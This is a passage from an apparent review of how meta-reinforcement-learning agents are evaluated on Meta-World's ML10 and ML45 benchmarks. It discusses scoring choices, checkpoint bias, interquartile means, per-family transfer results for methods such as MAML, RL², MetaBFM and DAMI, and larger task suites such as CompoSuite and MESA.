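    score[seed] = mean(results)
report interquartile_mean(score) and its 95% interval
```

Without the call to `init`, an agent that remembered earlier test positions would have more than the stated ten episodes to adapt. In the scored episodes, the foundation's loop passes the agent observations but not rewards. RL² needs the reward as an input, so a researcher testing it this way must add the reward to the observation.

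With five families, 40 positions per family and 13 episodes per position, one test takes 2,600 episodes, or up to 1.3 million steps. Running the full test at 20 points during You and Kurniawati's 20-million-step training on ML10 would take more steps than the training itself, so researchers may be tempted to use a smaller, noisier test for learning curves.

### Choices that change the score

Adaptation budgets differ widely, so scores from the three tests below aren't directly comparable. McLean and colleagues give an agent ten episodes, or up to 5,000 steps, of experience before scoring starts. The "zero-shot" test performance that You and Kurniawati report allows no episodes before scoring, although their agent still updates its estimate of the task as it acts. Taken literally, a zero-shot test gives MAML no data for its gradient step, so the score measures only MAML's starting policy.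 At the other extreme, METTA's test runs for 25 episodes.

Episode length determines how long an agent has for each attempt and how much experience each episode contains. *MATE* uses 300 steps on ML10, compared with Meta-World's usual 500. An agent that always takes 350 steps to place an object on a shelf would succeed every time under the usual limit but never under *MATE*'s. In other environments, a shorter limit can make an agent look better. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested an algorithm on Mountain Car, where a car must build up speed to climb a hill. With a limit of 200 steps instead of 10,000, average performance looked much better and varied less between runs, because the limit cut short the worst episodes.

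Meta-World counts a success at any step, so a longer episode gives a policy more chances to succeed and never cancels an earlier success. If success counts only at the last step, extra time can also hurt, for example when the agent knocks the puck away from the goal. The foundation's evaluation tools assume environments that end an episode as soon as the agent succeeds. A researcher who wants to know whether the puck stays at the goal therefore has to turn off early termination as well as read the success flag at the last step.

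A policy usually outputs a probability distribution over actions. During adaptation, sampling from this distribution helps the agent explore. For scoring, actions should probably be deterministic, which typically means taking the centre of the distribution. Random variation can spoil a precise movement, such as pressing a button to within 2 cm, but it can also free a stuck gripper.

Deterministic actions also make the scored episodes less informative. If the position is fixed and the agent has stopped adapting, the three episodes should have nearly the same outcome. The test then has about 200 independent results instead of 600. At a success rate of 30%, the standard error is roughly 3 percentage points instead of 2.

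The training budget can change which method wins. One method may learn quickly and level off at 30%, while another learns slowly and reaches 45%, so the first wins if training stops early. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* recommends checking whether the learning curve is still rising when training ends, since a rising curve means the score reflects early learning. METTA's low training budget is one of its strengths, as Najar and colleagues say, but METTA could rank differently against its rivals after longer training.

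Tuning also counts towards the budget. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) found that which algorithm looks best depends on how much each one is tuned, as well as on the metric and the data. Researchers usually know their own method better than the baselines, so running the baselines with default settings can favour the new method even when every agent trains for the same number of steps.

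### The best checkpoint and the last one

Researchers often test an agent at several points during training, called checkpoints. Each checkpoint's score is partly luck, because the policy keeps changing and the test has a limited number of episodes. Taking the highest score therefore favours lucky checkpoints. The 2021 Meta-World tables report average maximum success rates, so they have this bias.

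The scores below are invented. Agent A's checkpoints vary a lot around an average of 30%, and agent B's vary a little around 33%.

| Checkpoint | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 32% |
| 2 | 33% | 34% |
| 3 | 25% | 33% |
| 4 | 38% | 35% |
| 5 | 30% | 31% |
| 6 (final) | 26% | 33% |
| Average | 30% | 33% |
| Maximum | 38% | 35% |

B is better on average and at the end of training, but A has the higher maximum because its scores are noisier. If A's true success rate was 30% throughout, retesting checkpoint 4 would give about 30%, roughly 8 points below its first score.

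More frequent testing increases the bias. If the noise has a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest of ten independent scores is on average about 8 points above the true rate, and the highest of a hundred is about 13 points above. Neighbouring checkpoints usually have similar policies, so the real effect is smaller. Averaging over seeds doesn't remove the bias, because every seed's maximum is biased upward.

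Taking the maximum separately for each test family is even worse. Suppose one checkpoint opens drawers 80% of the time but never closes doors, and a later one closes doors 80% of the time but never opens drawers. The average of the two maxima is 80%, but each checkpoint averages only 40% across both families.

This effect was large enough to reverse a published ranking. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) examined results on Atari 100k, which tests how well agents learn 26 games from 100,000 steps each. The reported score for one method, CURL, was its highest from ten evaluations during training, and it appeared to beat an older method, DER. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, it scored far above CURL. Much of the apparent advantage of another method, SUNRISE, came from taking the best of eight settings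 for each game.

A reasonable argument for reporting the maximum score is that anyone who uses the agent would keep its best checkpoint. But choosing the checkpoint is then part of the method, and it has to be done on different tasks from the final test. Otherwise, the researcher has used the test families to develop the agent. In Meta-World, a researcher could set aside a few training families for choosing the checkpoint and use the five test families only once.

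The simplest alternative is to report the final checkpoint. An average over the end of training is less noisy, and *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the last 10% of training for its final scores. In the invented example, the last three checkpoints average 31% for A and 33% for B, which ranks the agents correctly.

### Ten seeds and the interquartile mean

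Training one method from ten random seeds produces ten different agents, and their scores can differ a lot. McLean and colleagues combine their ten seeds with the interquartile mean, or IQM, which drops the highest and lowest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives a version that works for any number of seeds. Sort the $n$ scores from lowest to highest, $x_{(1)} \leq \dots \leq x_{(n)}$, let $k$ be $n/4$ rounded down, and calculate

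$$\mathrm{IQM} = \frac{1}{n-2k} \sum_{j=k+1}^{n-k} x_{(j)}.$$

With ten seeds, $k = 2$, so the IQM is the average of the middle six. Take these invented success rates, in per cent:

26, 28, 29, 31, 32, 33, 34, 35, 37, 75.

The ordinary mean is 36%, which is higher than eight of the ten scores because one seed scored 75%. The IQM drops the two lowest scores (26% and 28%) and the two highest (37% and 75%), then averages the other six to get 32.3%, which better describes a typical run.

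A confidence interval shows how much the result might change with ten new seeds. Agarwal and colleagues recommend the bootstrap, which estimates this from the existing scores. The computer draws ten scores at random from the original ten, allowing repeats, and calculates their IQM. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the IQMs form the interval, which runs from just under 30% to about 41%. The upper end is high because about 7% of the draws contain the 75% seed at least three times, so at least one copy stays in the average after the IQM drops the top two scores. A standard $t$ interval around the ordinary mean is almost twice as wide, from 26% to 46%.

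Agarwal and colleagues based their advice on 100 runs of each of five algorithms on Atari 100k. They repeatedly picked a few of those runs and checked what a researcher with only that many would have reported. The median across games, the usual summary, varied so much that detecting a 10% improvement took about 100 runs. The interquartile mean (IQM) needed far fewer. They preferred it to the mean because a few games can dominate a mean, and to the median because an agent can score zero on nearly half the games without affecting its median.

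Part of this argument is weaker for Meta-World because a success rate can't exceed 100%. A single test family can therefore add at most 20 percentage points to an average over five. Atari scores have no fixed upper limit, and on one game some agents scored more than 50 times as high as a person. The mean is therefore a more reasonable summary in Meta-World than in Atari.

The IQM also depends on how the researcher combines the scores. They can average the five families within each seed and take the IQM of the ten results, or pool the scores from every task and seed, as Agarwal and colleagues describe, which gives 50 scores here. Pooling can produce strange results with only five families. If an agent always solves one family and never solves the others, its ten perfect scores all fall in the top quarter, which the IQM discards, so the pooled IQM is 0%. If it always solves four of the five,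 the pooled IQM is 100%. Averaging within each seed first gives 20% and 80%. This also better fits Meta-World's metric, which McLean and colleagues define as the mean success rate across tasks.

### What the interquartile mean hides

Two of ten seeds can fail completely without lowering the IQM. Suppose agent C scores 40% on eight seeds and 0% on the other two, while agent D scores 38% on all ten. C has the higher IQM, 40% against 38%, but the lower mean, 32% against 38%. D is probably the better choice for anyone who can train only once.

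In this case, the bootstrap interval reveals the problem. C's interval runs from 20% to 40% because some draws contain more than two failed seeds. A reader who sees only the IQM would miss the problem. Plotting all ten scores takes little space and shows the failures directly.

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* describes such failures in DQN, a widely used algorithm, on nearly every simple environment tested. In one environment, some agents learned to jump off a cliff in every episode. Dropping those runs hides a fault in the algorithm. The IQM makes more sense across a set of environments, some trivial and others nearly impossible, which was its original purpose according to the same paper.

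Rare failures may not appear in ten seeds. If 5% of training runs fail, there is a 60% chance that all ten seeds succeed. In one such case, DQN needed about 30 runs before its average was accurate.

The shaded band around a learning curve can also mislead, because papers define it differently. Najar and colleagues show one standard error on each side of the average over five seeds. With five values, that is only about a 63% confidence interval, and a 95% interval would be 2.8 times as wide. McLean and colleagues show 95% intervals, so bands of equal width in the two papers would not mean equal certainty.

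Overlapping intervals don't show that two methods are equally good. MAML and RL² tied with the V2 rewards, but that comparison used ten seeds and could easily have missed a modest difference. Agarwal and colleagues recommend calculating an interval for the difference itself, which shows how large an advantage is still consistent with the data. None of these intervals accounts for the uncertainty from having only five test families.

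### Versions and copied numbers

McLean and colleagues conclude from Meta-World's history that researchers should state which software and reward versions they used, and run the methods they compare against instead of copying published scores.

PCGrad, a multi-task method that adjusts the network's updates when two tasks call for conflicting changes, shows why the software version matters. Its published scores were 90% on MT10 and 70% on MT50, but McLean and colleagues got 70.5% and 45.8%, close to what another group had found in 2021. They suspect that the original experiments used an early version of Meta-World that is no longer available. If so, nobody can now check the higher scores, and a new method that reaches 80% on today's MT10 could be better or worse than the original PCGrad.

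Task names in the current release end in "v3", as in `reach-v3`, but there is no V3 reward. The same task can run with the V1 or V2 reward, so a researcher has to report the reward separately. The commit, an identifier for one exact state of the code, describes the software most precisely. The Farama Foundation's code page gives a commit for reproducing the results in the original Meta-World paper.

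Copying scores from even a careful paper is risky. On MT50 with V2 rewards, *Meta-World+* reports its own score for MOORE, another multi-task method, as 65.3% in the main comparison and 72.0% in the appendix. That gap of almost 7 points is larger than many claimed improvements.

A poor reimplementation can make a good method look weak, so rerunning a method doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. McLean and colleagues partly guard against this by printing their scores next to the published ones, so readers can see where they differ. A large mismatch needs an explanation before anyone treats the new score as correct.

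### The cost of doing it properly

One run takes roughly 6 hours on MT10, 12 on MT25 and 25 on MT50, so ten seeds of one method take about 60, 120 and 250 hours. McLean and colleagues' full multi-task comparison covered five methods and two reward versions on both MT10 and MT50. If every run took about that long, ten seeds of each combination would take about 3,100 hours, or 129 days, on a single card.

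Agarwal and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals from three runs are too narrow. Even ten runs may be too few when each seed gives one average, since they needed 20 to 30 runs for reliable intervals on single Atari games. Researchers copy scores or use fewer seeds because running the evaluation is expensive in compute, and using three seeds instead of ten reduces that compute by 70%.

McLean and colleagues suggest doing preliminary work on the 25-task sets and saving the largest sets for finished methods. For meta-RL, a small laboratory may do better running ML10 with many seeds than ML45 with two or three. Both sets have five test families, so ML45 takes more compute to train on without making the test more precise. ML45 is still needed to find out whether more training families help.

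### Checking whether two scores are comparable

A "no" to any of these questions is a reason not to rank two methods by their published scores:

- Did both agents train on the same task families and face the same test families and number of positions?
- Did both see the goal, or did neither?
- Did they get the same number of free episodes, of the same length, before scoring?
- Does success mean the same thing, and did both agents choose actions in the same way when scored?
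- Are both scores from the end of training, or from checkpoints chosen without the test families?
- Did both methods get similar amounts of training and tuning?
- Do the software and reward versions match?
- Did the researchers combine their seeds in the same way, with enough seeds to show failed runs?

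## What the scores show about adaptation to unseen tasks

In 2021, Yu and colleagues updated their paper with results for MAML, RL² and PEARL on ML10 and ML45, using ten seeds for each method. The scores are averages of maximum success rates, so they are all somewhat too high.

| Method | ML10 training | ML10 test | ML45 training | ML45 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 44.4% | 31.6% | 40.7% | 39.9% |
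| RL² | 86.9% | 35.8% | 70% | 33.3% |
| PEARL | 23.2% | 13% | 14.5% | 22% |

Yu and colleagues swap the ML10 test scores of MAML and RL² in their body text, but their table and a plot caption both give the scores above.

The train–test gap is the difference between training and test success. On ML10 it was 51 percentage points for RL², 13 for MAML and 10 for PEARL. RL² had the largest gap but also the best test score, so a small gap doesn't by itself mean that an agent adapts well. An agent that learned nothing would have no gap. On ML45 MAML's gap was less than one point, but MAML also failed on almost 60% of its training tasks.

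PEARL did better on ML45's five test families than on its training families. The novelty of the tasks can't have raised its score, so the test families were probably easier for it than the average training family. The gap between the two scores therefore reflects both novelty and a difference in difficulty. To separate them, a researcher could train a second agent with the five test families included and compare the two agents' scores on those five.

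Yu and colleagues tested reaching, pushing and pick-place on ML1, where only the positions change, and found room for improvement even there. RL² generalised best and PEARL worst, possibly because PEARL's task encoder was hard to train.

### Failing to learn and failing to transfer

An agent may fail to open a drawer because it never learned to grip and pull anything, or because it learned these skills on other objects and couldn't apply them to a drawer. Readers can't tell which happened from an average score over five task families, but they sometimes can from the scores for each family.

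Two later papers give such scores for MAML on ML10. Atamuradov (2025), in *Evaluating Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning on MetaWorld ML10 Benchmark*, studied MAML itself. Shang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics-Aware Meta-Imitation for Generalization to Unseen Robotic Manipulation*, mainly studied learning from demonstrations but also retrained MAML for comparison. Both used TRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm similar to PPO, in the outer loop. The table compares MAML's success on each test family with its success on the most similar training family. As before, the pairing is a judgement.

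| Test family | Nearest training family | Shang and colleagues: training → test | Atamuradov: training → test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door close | door open | 74% → 94% | 80% → 42% |
| Drawer open | drawer close | 98% → 23% | 55% → 4% |
| Sweep into | sweep | 4% → 25% | 25% → 20% |
| Lever pull | door open | 74% → 5% | 80% → 0% |
| Shelf place | pick-place | 4% → 0% | not given → 0% |
| Average of all families | | 39.6% → 29.3% | 21.0% → 13.2% |

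In Shang and colleagues' run, MAML almost never managed pick-place, so it had almost no carrying skill to transfer to shelf-place, and its zero there is not evidence about transfer. By contrast, MAML closed nearly every drawer and opened three-quarters of the doors, yet opened fewer than a quarter of the drawers. This looks like a real failure to recombine skills, which is what ML10 was meant to test.

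In both papers, closing a door accounts for almost two-thirds of the average test score. It contributes 18.8 of the 29.3 points in Shang and colleagues' run and 8.4 of the 13.2 in Atamuradov's. A door is one of the easier objects to move by accident, since a push from the right side will close it. An agent that could only close doors would score 20% on ML10, not far below some published results.

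Atamuradov also tracked success during training. At first, MAML did better on the test families than on the training families. Training success then kept rising, while test success levelled off and fell slightly. Atamuradov suggests that the early starting parameters were more general and that MAML later specialised in its training tasks, in which case stopping earlier might help. That is plausible, but door closing could also explain the early lead. A half-trained policy that pushes whatever is in front of it could close many doors, and this easy family counts for a fifth of the test score, more than any one family counts for in training. A separate curve for each test family would show which explanation is right.

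Atamuradov's scores are low partly because episodes lasted at most 150 steps instead of the usual 500. The paper lists only eight training families, leaving out push and pick-place. Those eight average 25.4%, so the reported average of 21.0% makes more sense if the agent trained on all ten and did badly on the missing two.

### Newer agents on the same test families

McLean and colleagues reran MAML and RL² on ML10 and ML45 and found that both performed modestly. With the V2 rewards, neither method was clearly ahead.

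Researchers have also tested several transformer-based agents on these two sets. TrMRL, the agent introduced in *Transformers are Meta-Reinforcement Learners*, replaces RL²'s recurrent network with a transformer. *Hierarchical Transformers are Efficient Meta-Reinforcement Learners* adds a second transformer. The first summarises a stretch of experience from each of several episodes, and the second combines the summaries so the agent can use what happened in earlier attempts. This agent generalised better than TrMRL and four older methods. The paper shows it closing a door and sweeping a block into a hole, two of ML10's five test tasks. These were also MAML's two best test families in both of the runs above, so success on them is weak evidence that the new agent can do a different kind of task.

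During training, GLiBRL, You and Kurniawati's agent, learns a set of features from which a simple linear model can predict the next state and reward. In a new task the features stay fixed, and the agent updates only its estimate of the linear model's weights, using an exact formula from Bayesian statistics. GLiBRL had the highest overall test success in a comparison that included TrMRL and AMAGO, but that zero-shot score doesn't show whether the agent improves with further attempts.

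### MetaBFM on ML1 and ML45

Grigsby and colleagues designed MetaBFM to pursue objectives for which it had received no reward in training. It builds on behaviour foundation models, which practise many made-up objectives instead of a fixed list of tasks. The model learns features $\phi(s)$ of each state and treats every objective as a weighted sum of them,

$$r_z(s) = \phi(s)^\top z,$$

where the vector $z$ sets the weights. It also learns a policy that takes $z$ as an input. In a new task, the agent collects some rewards, works out which $z$ would best explain them, and follows the policy for that $z$.

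MetaBFM combines this with ordinary meta-RL on the rewards of the training tasks. At test time, the same network can run in three modes. It acts like a standard meta-RL agent in reward-following mode, looks for new states in exploration mode, and estimates $z$ as above in reward-inference mode. Grigsby and colleagues call this last mode "zero-shot RL", although it uses experience from the test task.

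Their ML45 experiment used 100 positions for each of the 45 training families, so the agent trained on 4,500 task instances. The goals were hidden, episodes lasted 250 steps, and the simulated arm was a Franka instead of the usual Sawyer. To save computing time, they began training with recordings from an earlier meta-RL run that had taken several days. They trained only once, so we don't know how much the results would vary between seeds.

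MetaBFM was nearly perfect on six ML1 tests. On ML45's training families, it did about as well as a strong conventional meta-RL agent. On the five held-out families, it failed in both reward-following and reward-inference modes, and its success rate in reward-inference mode stayed near zero at every setting tested.

Grigsby and colleagues then gave the agent an easier new objective in all fifty environments, including the five held-out ones. The agent had to move its gripper to within 5 cm of a hidden point that stayed fixed throughout each trial. They chose only points near places the gripper had visited while exploring, so the agent could already make the movements it needed. In reward-inference mode, success kept rising long after the two episodes of a training trial. In the other two modes, it stayed near chance.

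So MetaBFM can learn a new objective from rewards if it already has the necessary skills. On the held-out families, it may lack the skill itself, such as putting a lid on a box. Or its features may be unable to express the reward for that task, in which case no choice of $z$ would produce the right behaviour. The gripper test doesn't distinguish these explanations. It also averages over all fifty environments, and the 45 familiar ones could account for most of the success.

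Results were similar for a simulated two-legged walker. MetaBFM trained on 10,000 different bodies but received rewards only for walking forward. In reward-inference mode, it gradually improved at walking backward and crouching, while the conventional meta-RL agent didn't respond to the new rewards.

### Checking whether the agent adapted

Researchers have several ways to check whether an agent adapted to a new task or already had a policy that suited it.

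The easiest check for adaptation is to compare success in the first and last episodes. MetaBFM passed this check in reward-inference mode on ML45's training families. With suitable settings, its success in the second episode was limited because the agent was still trying out guesses, but success then rose steadily through 25 episodes. In reward-following mode, the agent mostly repeated its first attempt.

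Hoppmann and Scholz report that TrMRL's success rate on ML1 push stays at about 50%, while the rate for VariBAD, an agent that maintains an estimate of its task, varies between 50% and 80%. Further attempts don't help TrMRL, so it isn't learning from its failures. One likely reason is that its input covers only its last five steps (*Hierarchical Transformers are Efficient Meta-Reinforcement Learners*), so it has no record of where the goal was in the previous episode.

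A flat curve near 100% is harder to interpret, because an agent may already adapt during its first episode by finding a hidden goal within the first few steps. Hiding the rewards from the agent, or repeatedly erasing its memory during the episode, would show how much its success depends on each.

Another check is to train a policy that can't adapt. It trains on the same task families with the same observations, but has no task label, no memory and no updates at test time. If this policy succeeds on 30% of held-out tasks, a meta-RL agent that succeeds on 32% has gained little from adapting. A trained MAML agent with its gradient step skipped is not an adequate substitute, because MAML chooses its starting parameters for how well they work after the step. Before the step, they may do worse than a policy trained to work without adapting.

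Researchers can also give an untrained network the same adaptation experience as the meta-RL agent. This shows whether earlier training helped at all, but the meta-RL agent can easily do better when the adaptation budget is small, because ten episodes are far too few to learn most Meta-World tasks from scratch. It would be more informative to train both agents until they can do the task and report how many fewer steps the meta-RL agent needed.

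Atamuradov compared MAML with an untrained network on four of ML10's test families over one to three gradient updates. On drawer-open and shelf-place, MAML's return rose sharply after the first update, but further updates raised it less or lowered it. On door-close, its return rose more slowly but kept rising. On lever-pull, MAML hardly beat the untrained network. A higher return does not necessarily mean that the agent completes the task. Although MAML adapted quickly on drawer-open and shelf-place, its success rates there were only 4% and 0%.

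### Fine-tuning without meta-learning

A stronger baseline for meta-RL is ordinary fine-tuning. The researcher trains one policy on all the training tasks, without optimising it for fast adaptation, and then continues training it on the test task. If this works equally well, the meta-learning isn't helping.

Early evidence favoured meta-learning. In Finn and colleagues' original MAML experiments, a policy pretrained on all the tasks sometimes learned a new one more slowly than a policy with random weights. But *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning* (Mandi, Abbeel and James, 2022) found that multi-task pretraining followed by fine-tuning did as well as or better than three meta-RL methods, and was simpler and took less computing to train. The paper recommended using this approach as a standard baseline and moving to harder benchmarks.

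The two results may differ because the agents' observations gave different information about the task. In Finn and colleagues' running tests, nothing in the observation showed whether the robot should run forward or backward. A policy trained on both directions without that information has to compromise between opposite movements, which makes it a poor starting point for adaptation. Mandi and colleagues used camera images, which often show what the task is. When they do, one policy can learn many tasks without compromising.

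Meta-World falls between these cases. Its observations don't include a label for the object, but some of the numbers contain information about which object it is. Mandi and colleagues' result therefore doesn't settle whether fine-tuning would match meta-RL on ML10. To find out, researchers would have to give both methods the same training families, the same observations and the same number of test episodes.

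### Adapting from demonstrations

Shang and colleagues' method, DAMI, reached 56.8% on ML10's test families and 37.5% on ML45's. In the same experiments, MAML with reinforcement learning reached 29.3% and 12.5%. However, DAMI learns by imitation rather than reinforcement, so the two methods solve different learning problems.

For each test family, DAMI receives ten complete demonstrations from a scripted expert controller. Each demonstration records a 3D point cloud of the scene, the robot's state and the expert's action at each step. DAMI then updates its network 200 times to match the expert's actions more closely. While acting, it can also refer to a written instruction and one full demonstration.

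DAMI's ten demonstrations of 200 steps each total 2,000 steps. That is fewer than the 5,000 that McLean and colleagues allow for adaptation, but DAMI's data are far more useful because they contain the solution. A meta-RL agent that encounters a lever for the first time has to find out which way it turns and where it should end up, whereas DAMI is given ten examples of the lever being pulled correctly. Its score shows how well a robot can learn a new task from someone who can already do it. This is useful in practice because people can often demonstrate a job to a robot, but the score isn't evidence that the robot could have learned the job by trial and error.

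The scores are also somewhat high because Shang and colleagues averaged the five best checkpoints for each task and seed.

DAMI provides unusually clear evidence of adaptation because Shang and colleagues varied the number of updates on ML10's test families while keeping the starting network the same.

| Updates | Success on ML10's test families |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7.8% |
| 1 | 14.4% |
| 5 | 23.2% |
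| 20 | 23.2% |
| 50 | 35.4% |
| 100 | 54.7% |
| 200 | 56.8% |
| 500 | 56.2% |

Most of the final score therefore comes from training on the test task. Without weight updates, DAMI had an instruction and a demonstration but could hardly use them on an unfamiliar task. It needed surprisingly few demonstrations for this training, reaching 45.2% with one and 54.2% with five.

Adapting for longer can make performance worse. On a real robot arm, DAMI stacked one cube on another in 1 of 10 trials after 300 updates, 9 of 10 after 500, and 2 of 10 after 800. The main result uses 500 updates, so it may depend heavily on that choice.

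DAMI's experiments also bear on Mandi and colleagues' question, but for imitation learning instead of reinforcement learning. Shang and colleagues replaced DAMI's MAML training with ordinary training and kept the 200 updates at test time. Success on ML10's test families fell from 57.9%, for a MAML version that kept the inner-loop and outer-loop data separate, to 55.5%. The difference is smaller than the variation between evaluation seeds, and each version came from a single training seed, so MAML may not have helped at all.

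MAML helped several simpler policies. DP3, an imitation method that takes 3D observations of the scene as input but no instruction or demonstration, reached 48.9% on ML10 with ordinary fine-tuning and 55.1% with MAML. Three similar policies gained between 5 and 18 points. For DP3 and two of the others, most of the gain came from opening drawers, where DP3's success rose from 70% to 100%.

When Shang and colleagues gave DP3 a written instruction and no MAML, it also reached 55.1%. With both an instruction and a demonstration, adding MAML made almost no difference (53.4% against 53.1%). This fits the explanation for Mandi and colleagues' result, that ordinary pretraining gives a policy a good starting point if it can identify the task, and meta-learning can help more if it can't.

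None of these experiments includes a network trained only on the ten demonstrations, so it isn't clear how much the earlier training contributed. On ML45, ordinary fine-tuning of DP3 reached 37.5%, the same as DAMI.

The DP3 results also allow a rare comparison between holding a task family out of training and including it. On ML10, where sweep-into is a test family, DP3 succeeded on 16.7% of attempts after fine-tuning. On ML45, where sweep-into is a training family, it succeeded on only 15.0%. The low test score therefore probably has little to do with the task being new, since DP3 learns sweep-into poorly from ten demonstrations even when the family is included in training.

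### Why new positions are easier than new families

By 2026 an agent could be nearly perfect on ML1 and still fail on all of ML45's test families. Possible explanations include weak learning algorithms, too few training families, and held-out tasks that past experience can't help with.

Weak algorithms are a less convincing explanation for poor adaptation to unseen tasks than they were in 2021, when MAML and PEARL failed on most of their training tasks. Since then, agents that learn their training tasks much better have often gained little on new ones. DAMI succeeded on 79% of ML45's training tasks and DP3 on 47%, but they tied on the test families. Algorithms still make some difference. The agent with two transformers, for example, generalised better than TrMRL. Scores from separate papers are a poor guide to the size of that difference because the conditions vary. Najar and colleagues let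 their agents see the goals on ML10 and ML45, whereas MetaBFM had to find them.

McLean and colleagues favour the second explanation. On ML1, an agent can interpolate between the positions it knows, but adding positions doesn't fill the gaps between task families, and MetaBFM's 4,500 training instances didn't help it with the five new families. MAML's flat scores across training set sizes count somewhat against this explanation, but the test families changed along with the training set.

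The third explanation can't be true of every held-out family, because closing a door is clearly related to opening one and most methods can do it. The explanation is more plausible for pulling a lever, where MAML barely beat an untrained network, but researchers have tested it the least of the three. If experience with doors and drawers is useless for a lever, a pretrained agent should need as many steps to learn lever-pull as an agent that starts from scratch. Running this comparison for each of the five families would show where past experience helps.

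The second explanation seems the most likely, mainly because an agent that trains on 45 families can earn nearly all the available reward by recognising which family it is in and using the matching skill. After enough training, every object is familiar, so the agent never has to learn how an unfamiliar one moves. The target-speed tests had the same weakness, with one skill instead of 45. This explanation would also explain why MetaBFM in reward-following mode does well on its training families while mostly repeating its first attempt. With enough families, storing a separate skill for each would become harder than learning how to learn them, but the existing results don't show how many families that would take.

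## Building a wider range of tasks than fifty hand-made ones

If agents fail on new task families because 45 training families are too few, a wider range of tasks should help. McLean and colleagues want future suites to include tasks that differ more than ML1's changes of position but less than the separate families in ML10 and ML45.

Many possible tasks fall between pushing a puck to a new spot and opening a window. An agent could push a mug instead of a puck, then push the mug around a wall, then lift it over the wall onto a shelf. Each change is small, but together they make a different task. A suite with many such steps would show how far an agent's skills generalise.

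### Where more tasks come from

*MESA* (Wilcox, Chang and colleagues, 2026) lists 18 suites of robot tasks. The smallest has 7 tasks and the largest, the paper's own, has 1,021. Meta-World, with 50, is near the middle. However large it is, a suite is a good test of adaptation only if it has held-out tasks that relate to the training tasks in a known way.

The table compares five suites, including one toy problem. The results come from different kinds of agent, so they don't show which suites are harder.

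| Suite | Tasks | How designers make them | Training / held-out | Main result on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLBench | 100 | by hand | 25 / 5 in the FS25 split | 10.8% for the best of five imitation methods |
| MTBench | 50 with an arm, 20 with a walking robot | Meta-World's tasks, plus generated terrain | no held-out families | none |
| CompoSuite | 256 | every combination of 16 parts | 240 / 16 or 224 / 32, among others | 88% for the best agent on the 32 |
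| MESA | 1,021 | templates filled with different objects | 70 / 70 for the single arm | 47% on new combinations, 26% on new kinds of object |
| ColorGrid | practically unlimited | random maps and payoffs | 10,000 / 10,000 of each | needs many maps and many payoffs |

### Larger suites and faster simulators

The simplest way to widen a suite is to write more tasks by hand, but it is hard to get the difficulty right. On RLBench's five held-out tasks, almost all of the 10.8% that Shang and colleagues report for DAMI came from opening a door. No method they tested ever succeeded at taking out a light bulb, turning on a television or taking an item out of a drawer. LIBERO, a suite of 130 tasks, is too easy for the best current models. Wilcox and colleagues note that the best robot models now exceed 98% on it, while all current models score close to zero on versions with harder changes.

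The newer suite ManiSkill3 adds many tasks that need dexterous handling, but McLean and colleagues group it with suites that mostly lack the shared interface meta-RL needs.

Other suites keep the job the same and change its surroundings in a controlled way. According to *Benchmarking World Models for Continual Learning on Compositional Tasks* (2026), THE COLOSSEUM alters RLBench tasks along fourteen environmental axes. CausalWorld similarly generates tasks by varying the physical properties of objects. If an agent fails only when one factor changes, the researcher knows which factor to investigate. But these tests mostly extend the ML1 kind of variation, because the agent is still doing the same job, such as opening a drawer, in a different setting.

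MTBench speeds up Meta-World but doesn't widen its range of tasks. *Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks* describes how it runs many simulations at once on a graphics card. A multi-task version of PPO completed 200 million steps on ten tasks in about 22 minutes. At that rate, a run of a billion steps would take under two hours, and ten such runs with different held-out task families would take less than a day. A SAC agent needed about 12 hours for the same 200 million steps, so the time saved depends heavily on the learning algorithm.

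Meta-RL agents with long memories are also slower to train. Grigsby and colleagues used MTBench's simulator for their Meta-World experiments, and their training runs across all domains still took 12 to 36 hours each. MTBench replaces Meta-World's Sawyer arm with a Franka and retunes the rewards, so its scores aren't comparable with those from the original Meta-World.

### Building tasks from parts

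CompoSuite gets 256 tasks from only 16 parts. *Iterative Compositional Data Generation for Robot Control* (2025) lists four for each of these roles:

| Role | Choices |
|---|---|
| Robot arm | IIWA, Jaco, Panda, Gen3 |
| Object | box, dumbbell, plate, hollow box |
| Obstacle | none, wall before the object, doorway before the object, wall before the goal |
| Objective | pick and place, push, put on a shelf, put in a trash can |

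Each task uses one choice from each row, which gives $4^4 = 256$ tasks. The designer can therefore say exactly what is new about a held-out task. *A Large Recurrent Action Model* holds out all 16 tasks in which the Panda arm has to get around a wall to reach the object. The training set has 48 tasks with the Panda and 48 with that wall, so the agent has practised with each but never with the two together. In ML10, by contrast, how lever pulling relates to the training tasks is a matter of judgement.

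In early experiments, CompoSuite compared one large network with a modular agent, which has a separate small network for each part of a task. It told both agents which parts made up each task and gave them no practice on the held-out tasks.

| Training tasks | One network | Modular agent |
|---|---|---|
| 56 | 18% | 8% |
| 224 | 41% | 88% |

More training tasks clearly helped here, unlike in McLean and colleagues' comparison of MAML on ML10, ML25 and ML45, but they also made the test tasks more similar to the training tasks. Every CompoSuite task has 12 neighbours that differ from it in a single part. With 56 training tasks chosen at random, an unseen task has on average between two and three neighbours in the training set, compared with between ten and eleven with 224.

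The agents may still have done more than reuse the policy from a similar training task. For each unseen task, the designers found the neighbouring training task whose policy worked best on it. That policy's success rate was a poor predictor of how well the agent did, which suggests that the agents were recombining parts of what they had learned.

An agent needs to see a part in several combinations before it can use that part in a new combination. When only one of the 56 training tasks was pick-and-place, the success rate on the other pick-and-place tasks was 9% for the single network and 1% for the modular agent.

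The agents knew the parts in advance, so none of this is adaptation in the meta-RL sense. A meta-RL version would withhold that information and give the agent some attempts to work it out. CompoSuite is well suited to this because its observations give an object's position but not its shape, so an agent would have to find out by touch whether it was holding a box or a dumbbell.

### A thousand tasks from templates

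MESA builds its tasks from templates, such as putting one object on another. Software fills in the objects and adds others as distractors, so that several tasks are possible in each scene. A written instruction specifies which one the robot must do. The software makes training demonstrations by adapting a small number of human recordings and joining pieces of them together.

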